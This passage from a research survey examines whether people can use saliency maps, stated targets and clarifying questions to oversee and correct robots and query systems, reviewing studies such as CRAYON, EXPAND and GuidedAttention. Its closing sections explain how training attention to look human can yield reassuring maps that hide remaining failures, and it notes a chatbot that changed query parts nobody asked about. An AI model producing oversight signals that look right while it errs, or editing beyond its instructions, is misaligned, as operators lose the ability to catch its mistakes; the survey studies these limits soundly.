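People's distances from the laptop also varied more after the statement than after a plain request, although the average was about the same. Some people apparently took "uncertain about the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others kept as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, so an image might be more useful alongside the words than in place of them. The robot's statement was always correct in this experiment. A wrong one would have directed people, and the weighting, towards an aim that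 the robot had already learned.

The replay didn't help here, whereas the sample runs in Gu and colleagues' study did. The faults here were probably harder to see. It's obvious when a robot never reaches its goal, but someone watching one arm movement may not realise that the arm passed too close to a laptop. After the replay, participants often misidentified the aim that the robot hadn't learned. Gu and colleagues also showed five runs instead of one, and repeated them after every round.

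### Errors in database queries

Systems that turn written questions into database queries also misinterpret instructions. For example, a user might ask for the names of singers over 30 and get a query that leaves out the age. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such mistakes show up in the words that influence a model, and how people repair them.

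They took 200 questions, of which a model called SmBoP had answered 140 correctly and 60 incorrectly, although their later breakdown by type of error covers only 40 wrong answers. Two people who knew the query language marked the important words in each question. To find the words that mattered to the model, Ning and colleagues replaced words with plausible alternatives and measured the effect on the output. They call the result the model's attention, but it is a perturbation measure and doesn't use attention weights. They then calculated how many of the human-marked words $W_h$ were among the model's top $K$ words $W_m$:

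$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|W_m\cap W_h|}{|W_h|}$$

At every $K$ from 1 to 20, the model's top $K$ words covered a significantly smaller share of the words that people had marked when the query was wrong than when it was correct. This suggests that a word map could contain some warning of an error. But the top six words covered only 49.1% of the marked words on average. Questions averaged 12 words, so six words picked at random would cover about 50%.

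Question length could also explain part of the difference in coverage between correct and wrong queries. Six random words would cover, on average, two thirds of the marked words in a nine-word question but only one third in an 18-word question. If longer questions are harder, they will have both lower coverage and more errors, even if the model's choice of words is unrelated to the errors. Coverage didn't differ significantly between types of error, so a user who noticed poor coverage still wouldn't know whether to fix a table, a column or a condition.

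Nobody showed these word scores to users. In a separate experiment, 26 people with varying knowledge of the query language tried to repair wrong queries, with four kinds of help.

| Help | Queries repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| None, edit the query directly | 55% | 110 s |
| Explanation in steps, with menus for changing matches | 56% | 111 s |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 s |
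| Chatbot | 53% | 129 s |

None of the differences in this table was significant. If participants ignored the help they were offered, Ning and colleagues counted the query as a direct edit. This may have made direct editing look better than it was, since people are likely to skip the help when the mistake is obvious. On easy queries, direct editing took 32 seconds, compared with 56 to 96 seconds for the other methods. All the queries were wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether any method would lead people to change a correct one.

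The step-by-step explanation split a long query into shorter ones, described each in plain language and showed its result. People could tell roughly where the mistake was if a step returned an empty result. Half of the participants ranked it the most useful of the four kinds of help. Most said it helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them fix errors. The menus let them replace one database item with another, but not add a missing condition or reorganise the query. The chatbot accepted a wider range of corrections but sometimes changed a part of the query that the user hadn't mentioned.

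Like the people who commented on the income model's bars, these users could see more of what was wrong than they could express through the controls. For the singers' query, a word map might show that "over 30" had little influence, and the steps would show that no step filters by age. In either case, the user needs a way to add the filter.

### Stating the interpretation directly

A robot's display could state how the robot has interpreted the instruction instead of showing a map. If the robot is told to "put the bowl on the plate" but mistakes a mug for the bowl, the display might outline the mug and label it "object to pick up". The operator can then answer "no, the bowl" without working out what a bright patch means. An outline also separates two adjacent objects, whereas a coarse heat map may cover both with a single blob.

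A robot can put the same information into a question. *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes a robot that points at an object and asks "Do you mean ...?" when several objects fit an instruction. The person can answer yes or no, or give a correction such as "no, the cup on the left". The robot first describes the object by its appearance. If that description is too similar to those of the other candidates, it describes the object by its relation to something else. *Composing Pick-and-Place Tasks By Grounding Language* (2021) describes a similar approach that generates several descriptions of each candidate and chooses the least ambiguous.

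When the robot asks a question, the software can easily use the operator's answer. If the operator says "no" while the robot points at the mug, the software can rule out the mug and keep the other candidates. If the operator presses stop while looking at a heat map, the software can't determine which interpretation they rejected.

Software could also use a heat map to choose what to ask the operator. If the map marks both the bowl and the mug, the robot could ask which one the operator meant. The operator would only have to understand the question, so success with such a system wouldn't show that people can interpret heat maps.

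Nobody seems to have compared these displays with a heat map by training a robot on the feedback people give after seeing each one. So the table below is based on what each display shows, not on measured results.

| Display | What the operator can correct with it | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Influence from an unexpected region, such as a bare patch of table | What the robot took the region to be, and what it will do there |
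| Named or outlined target | The wrong object | A wrong relation, such as "beside" instead of "on" |
| Clarifying question | An unclear reference, before the arm moves | A mistake the robot makes without any sign of doubt |
| Plan in steps | A missing step, a wrong order or a wrong relation | A movement that doesn't follow the plan |
| Sample runs | A place or situation that needs more teaching | The reason for the failure |
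| Statement of an unclear aim | An aim that earlier demonstrations didn't make clear | A fault that isn't on the robot's list of aims |

Clarifying questions won't prevent every mistake, because the robots described above ask only when they can't settle on one object. A policy that has learned to fetch the tomato sauce in a certain scene may show no uncertainty when the operator asks for the barbecue sauce, and therefore not ask. A display that always names the target before the arm moves would let the operator catch this mistake, but the operator would have to read it every time.

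Unlike a named target, a heat map can show that a robot chose the right object for the wrong reason. If the robot chose the bowl only because of the red mat under it, the named target would still be correct, but a heat map might highlight the mat, as maps highlighted the snow behind the wolves.

A robot's stated target is also useful only if the arm acts on it. In some robots, a separate component picks the object and then sends the arm to it, so naming that object accurately reports the robot's choice. A VLA policy would need an extra output trained to name an object, and that output, like the focus map that Park and colleagues trained, might not match what the arm does. It could name the bowl while the gripper closes on the mug.

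## Can people correct a system by correcting its map?

The people who saw the income model's bars often knew what they wanted to change, but the model could learn only from their answers of "above" or "below". An obvious remedy is to let people correct the explanation itself, so that they can use the map to tell the system where to look. For example, if the robot's map highlights the mug, an operator could mark the mug as irrelevant or drag the highlight to the bowl.

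Correcting a system's map corrects the system only if its behaviour depends on the map. With most of the policies described so far, an operator who edited the heat map would change only the picture on the screen.

### Penalising the wrong region

The usual way to connect the two is through training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In a simplified form, the rule is

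$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_p m_p\,s_p^2$$

Here $m_p$ is 1 if a person marked part $p$ of the input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, $s_p$ is the saliency of that part, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues used gradients as the saliency. Suppose a person marks the snow behind a wolf as irrelevant, the snow has a saliency of 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.41. If training reduces the snow's saliency to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.005. The wolf's saliency adds nothing to the penalty because nobody marked the wolf as irrelevant.

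Teso and Kersting's *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) describes a loop in which the system shows a prediction with an explanation, the person corrects either or both, and the system trains on the correction before continuing. In 2020, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used such a loop on a plant-research task, where a scientist revised a deep network by giving feedback on its explanations.

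A lower penalty doesn't prove that the system has stopped using the wrong cue. Let $s$ be the amount of snow in a photograph, and suppose that every training photograph has either none ($s=0$) or a full covering ($s=1$). If snow simply adds $s$ to the score for "wolf", the gradient is 1 everywhere and the penalty is large. But training could replace $s$ with

$$g(s)=3s^2-2s^3,\qquad g'(s)=6s(1-s)$$

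This function is also 0 without snow and 1 with full snow, but its gradient is 0 in both cases. The penalty is therefore 0, but removing all the snow still lowers the score by 1, as before. Penalties on attention or Grad-CAM maps can fail for a different reason. Deep networks mix information between positions, so training could move the bright patch onto the wolf without removing the snow's influence. Someone has to change the snow and check the model's answer to find out whether the snow still matters.

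### Marking what matters in a game

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built that kind of change into the training. Their method, EXPAND, is for software agents that learn to play games. A trainer watches a replay, presses a key to judge an action good or bad, and marks the parts of the picture that matter for the decision with boxes. The software then makes five copies of the picture in which everything outside the boxes is blurred to a different degree. The agent should value its actions about equally in the original picture $s$ and in each blurred copy $f_i(s)$, so training reduces the average difference between

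$$Q(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad Q(f_i(s),a)$$

over all copies $i$ and actions $a$. Suppose the agent values steering left at 0.5 and steering right at 0.8, and blurring the scenery changes these to 0.5 and 0.6. The average difference for that copy is 0.1, which shows that the scenery influenced the agent. The function $g$ couldn't hide from this test if the blur removed most of the snow. A cue that survives blurring, such as the overall brightness of the sky, still could.

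Guan and colleagues tried the method with three graduate students as trainers on Enduro, a car-racing game in which the agent had to overtake as many cars as possible. Each method ran three times, with at most 30 minutes of human time per run. Trainers who gave only good-or-bad judgements made 2,405 on average, while those who also marked regions made 2,026, or 16% fewer. The agent still learned significantly better from the judgements with regions. Guan and colleagues show this in learning curves but do not give a final score, and three runs of one game are too few to estimate the usual size of the gain.

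The marking took little effort partly because an object detector and a tracker had already drawn boxes around the lanes and cars, so trainers mainly had to remove the irrelevant boxes. The software also applied each judgement to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, so the two totals may include many copies of the same decision.

Guan and colleagues ran larger tests with simulated trainers on five games. In two of them, the agent needed about 35% less experience to play almost perfectly when trainers marked regions as well as giving good-or-bad judgements than when they gave judgements alone. In a third, Montezuma's Revenge, marking regions made no clear difference. Blurring the whole picture or cropping it at random generally didn't help and sometimes did harm, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which regions matter. Another comparison, much closer to Ross and colleagues'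 rule, penalised the agent when its attention differed from the marked regions. That agent failed to learn a usable way of playing any of the five games. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the map conflicted with earning reward.

The trainers never saw the agent's own map. They saw the agent's action and the tracker's boxes, and marked the regions that ought to matter without knowing which ones the agent was using. EXPAND is therefore evidence that information about regions can improve feedback, but it did not test whether people can read a map. It also suggests that a test of maps should compare marking regions with a heat map to marking them on a plain picture. If people can mark useful regions on a plain picture, a heat map is worth showing only if it helps them choose better regions or choose them faster.

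### Answering yes or no about a map

*Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) presents CRAYON, a method in which people judge the system's maps by answering a yes-no question instead of drawing. For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, people saw a training photograph with its Grad-CAM map and answered the question "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?"

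The classifier had a false cue to learn, because 95% of the training photographs showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. Two people judged each map. If both answered yes, the software treated the map as relevant, and if both answered no, as irrelevant. It discarded the map as guidance if they disagreed. With $M_p$ for the old map's brightness at position $p$ and $M'_p$ for the new map's, the software then continued training the classifier with one of two penalties:

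$$\text{yes: }\sum_p M'_p(1-M_p),\qquad \text{no: }\sum_p M'_p M_p$$

The new map should stay within the old one if people answered yes, and highlight other areas if they answered no. Suppose the old map has 1.0 on the water, 0.2 on the bird and 0 on the sky, and both people answer no. Keeping the same map gives a penalty of 1.04. A map with 1.0 on the bird and 0.2 on the water has a penalty of 0.4, but a map with everything on the sky has no penalty. A "no" rules out the water without showing where the bird is, so the classifier has to find the bird from the labels and from the maps that people accepted.

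Lee and colleagues tested the classifier on photographs in which half the birds of each kind appeared on the "wrong" background. The table gives accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background and the average accuracy over all four.

| Further training | Worst combination | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 72.1% |
| More training without guidance | 22.5% | 70.2% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty, with exact outlines | 54.0% | 82.3% |
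| Exact boxes around the birds | 66.4% | 85.9% |
| "No" answers only | 46.6% | 76.3% |
| "Yes" answers only | 67.4% | 83.6% |
| "Yes" and "no" answers | 72.3% | 85.2% |

This tests behaviour, so it avoids the problem with judging success by the penalty. The classifier depended less on the background, but still depended on it somewhat, since the worst combination remained 13 points below the average. The "yes" answers contributed more to this improvement, as the sky example would suggest.

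Across this and two other sets of images, Lee and colleagues collected answers from 5,893 people recruited online. Two answers for each of the 4,795 bird photographs make 9,590 answers, but fewer were enough. With 500 photographs, or about 1,000 answers, accuracy in the worst combination reached 69.7%. The extra training took under five minutes on one graphics processor. Lee and colleagues don't report what they paid or how long people took, so the saving over drawing outlines is plausible but unmeasured.

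CRAYON may be the best evidence that people can use a saliency map to improve a system, but its task suited the maps unusually well. The researchers had already found the fault and written a question that exposed it, and people only had to judge where the highlight was. Someone could answer "no" without knowing that the classifier was using the background, or even that anything was wrong with it. The engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag wouldn't know to ask such a question.

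The answers may also have worked mainly as rough labels of where the birds were. Lee and colleagues used the same maps and answers to train networks of a different design, whose own maps nobody had judged. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 66.2% to 76.7%. This suggests that the answers could also help other classifiers that confuse birds with backgrounds.

### Moving the points a robot acts on

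Both methods change a system through further training, which is too slow for an operator whose robot is about to reach for the mug. Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedAttention*, let a person correct a robot before a single run. Their policy doesn't use a heat map. It predicts a few keypoints, which appear as crosses on the camera image, and works as follows:

1. A person clicks on the important places in the first frame of each training demonstration, such as the rims of two cups. Tracking software follows those places through the other frames.
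2. The policy learns to predict the points from the camera images, and to generate movements from the points and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. At the start of a new run, the user can look at the predicted points and click to move any that are wrong.
4. The tracking software carries the moved points forward, and the policy acts on them for the rest of the run. Points on fixed objects stay where they are.

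The movement depends on the points by design, but how strictly depends on the version. Inside the policy, each point starts as a feature vector $f$, a list of numbers that a linear formula turns into coordinates:

$$p=Af+b$$

The default version passes $f$ to the part that generates the movement. If, in a simplified case, $f$ had two numbers and the horizontal coordinate were their sum, the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 2) would both put the cross at 4 but could lead to different movements. The cross might therefore not show everything that affects the arm. When a user moves a point, the software chooses the shortest vector that fits the new position, which for 4 is (2, 2). An extra training penalty pushes the predicted vectors towards the same choice, so they can carry less information that the cross doesn't show.

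A second version passes on only the coordinates, so the crosses show everything the movement generator receives from the camera. A distracting object can still affect the arm, but only by shifting a cross, which the user could see. None of the heat maps in the earlier sections is guaranteed to show everything the system uses from the image.

The policy also had to be trained to use corrections. During training, the software randomly switched between the predicted vectors and vectors computed from the correct points. When Murooka and colleagues left out this step, the policy succeeded in 81% of familiar simulated runs on its own, but in only 26% when someone corrected its points. The accurate corrections lowered the success rate because they reached the policy in an unfamiliar form. Editing the attention of an ordinary VLA policy could cause the same problem.

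The three tasks in the main simulated tests were pulling a cable through a gap, putting a ring over a pole, and scooping particles into a box. In the unfamiliar conditions, the target was outside its training positions, coloured squares covered the table, or both.

| Condition | Ordinary policy without points | Default version, predicted points | Default version, corrected points | Coordinates only, predicted points | Coordinates only, corrected points |
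|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 67.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| New positions | 45.6% | 55.6% | 70.0% | 55.6% | 68.9% |
| New appearance | 54.4% | 45.6% | 76.7% | 70.0% | 81.1% |
| Both | 28.9% | 34.4% | 67.8% | 38.9% | 63.3% |

Murooka and colleagues report that correction added about 15 to 30 points under unfamiliar conditions, and the figures in the table range from 11 to 33. On a real robot, correction added 20 to 40 points when the objects were in new positions, and roughly 80 when colourful blocks surrounded a towel the robot had to fold.

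Success depended on how the policy received the corrections and which points were corrected. On the ring task with both changes, the default version succeeded in 83% of runs with corrected points. Policies that received the same information painted onto the camera image succeeded in 33% of runs with boxes and 3% with dots. Correcting only the point on the ring gave 17% success, and correcting only the point on the pole gave 57%. Precision mattered less, but an error of 8 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide still lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

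The paper refers to "users" but describes no participants and doesn't identify who made the corrections. Nobody had to notice unaided that the robot was about to fail. The researchers compared runs with and without correction, in conditions they had set up themselves. The results are therefore strong evidence for the last of the four conditions for a helpful map, that a correction reaches the system and changes what it does. They don't show whether an operator would see that a cross was in the wrong place and realise that it mattered. That judgement matters in practice because correcting the points gained only 1 to 3 percentage points in familiar conditions, so an operator who checked every run would mostly waste their time.

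A cross on the wrong object should be easier to spot than a heat map is to interpret, since a cross marks one place and its intended meaning is fixed in advance. But each policy learned a single task and takes no written instruction, so the corrections fixed failures to locate a target, not misreadings of words. A version for the bowl task might show one cross for the object and another for the destination. The operator could then drag a cross from the mug to the bowl before the arm moved, when a correction is most likely to work, but still couldn't use the crosses to explain that the bowl should go under the plate.

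### Training attention on gaze and objects

Several projects from 2026 go back to training, but without asking anyone to judge or correct a map. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where people looked while they controlled a robot. Twenty people gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, watching the robot's camera picture on a screen with an eye tracker. The software turned their gaze into a share $G_j$ for each image patch $j$ and compared it with the policy's attention $S_j$ from the instruction to the same patch:

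$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The sum is zero when the two distributions match. If a person's gaze is 80% on the bowl and 20% on the mug, and the policy's attention is 20% on the bowl and 80% on the mug, the sum is 0.83. The eye tracker is needed only for training.

Over 18 real tasks with 100 runs each, gaze training raised the success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. The weight $\lambda$ had to be tiny. In six of the tasks, the policy succeeded in 59.5% of runs without gaze training, 73.5% with a weight of 0.001, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. Training attention towards the centre of the image instead gave 55.5%, and spreading it evenly gave 49.5%, both below the 59.5% without attention training. Human gaze therefore seems to contain useful information about the task, but forcing the policy to copy it closely lowers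 its success rate.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used the same kind of penalty with gaze data that a separate model mostly predicted from video. Average success on four groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, but a strong penalty reduced it to 41.6%. Some of the largest gains came on instructions that identify a bowl by its position, such as the bowl next to the plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%. That is encouraging, because the policies that Kwon and colleagues tested often misinterpreted such references. The evidence from physical robots is less clear, because the paper reports such trials in one place and states in another that none had taken place.

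*A3-VLA* (2026) replaces gaze with the objects themselves, which software finds in the training demonstrations. A patch that stays still before the gripper makes contact and changes afterwards probably belongs to the object being handled. The training then sets a minimum for the attention that the instruction's words give to that object:

$$\big[\max(0,\;\eta-a_{\text{target}})\big]^2$$

If the minimum $\eta$ is 0.3 and the object gets 0.1 of the attention, the penalty is 0.04. The penalty is zero if the object gets 0.3 or more, which leaves the policy free to distribute the rest. The penalty and a second objective, which brings the internal vectors for the object and the instruction closer together, jointly raised π0's average success rate on five groups of simulated tasks from 47% to 64%.

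In all three projects, the people or the software supplied the right place to look, and nobody detected a mistake. The higher success rates show that such information can improve a policy, but not that the policy's map has become a better guide for an operator.

### Attention that looks right when the robot is wrong

Training attention towards human gaze or the named object can make the map worse at warning of mistakes, because it rewards the policy for producing maps that operators would find reassuring. Pani and Yang found that the policy's ten most attended patches contained 19% of the predicted gaze before training and 51% after. They argue that the resulting maps increase trust in the robot. But they give one overlap figure per model, not separate figures for successful and failed runs, so readers can't tell whether the maps became better or worse at revealing failures. In visual question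 answering, Ray and colleagues trained an attention map to look human, and it was almost as relevant for wrong answers as for right ones.

Training a robot's attention could make its remaining failures harder to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 100 runs, and its attention misses the named object in 60% of those failures. An operator who watches the attention map and stops the robot whenever that happens prevents 30 failures and lets 20 through. After attention training, the robot fails in only 40 of 100 runs, but its attention misses the object in just 10% of those failures. The same operator now prevents 4 failures and lets 36 through, so the operator ends up with more failures even though the robot has improved.

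The risk is greatest if the arm can still move without relying on the improved attention. Pani and colleagues train the attention from the instruction to the image. In π0.5, a similar map already followed a moved bottle while the gripper went to the bottle's old position. A penalty on that attention could make the map tidier while the instruction still drives the movement directly. The gains in success suggest that the training usually affects the movement, but they don't show that it does so in the run an operator is watching.

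Anyone who wants to show such a map to an operator should therefore measure it again after the training, separately for successful and failed runs. If the bowl is equally bright in both, the display needs a signal that the training didn't reward, such as whether the planned movement changes when the software hides the mug.
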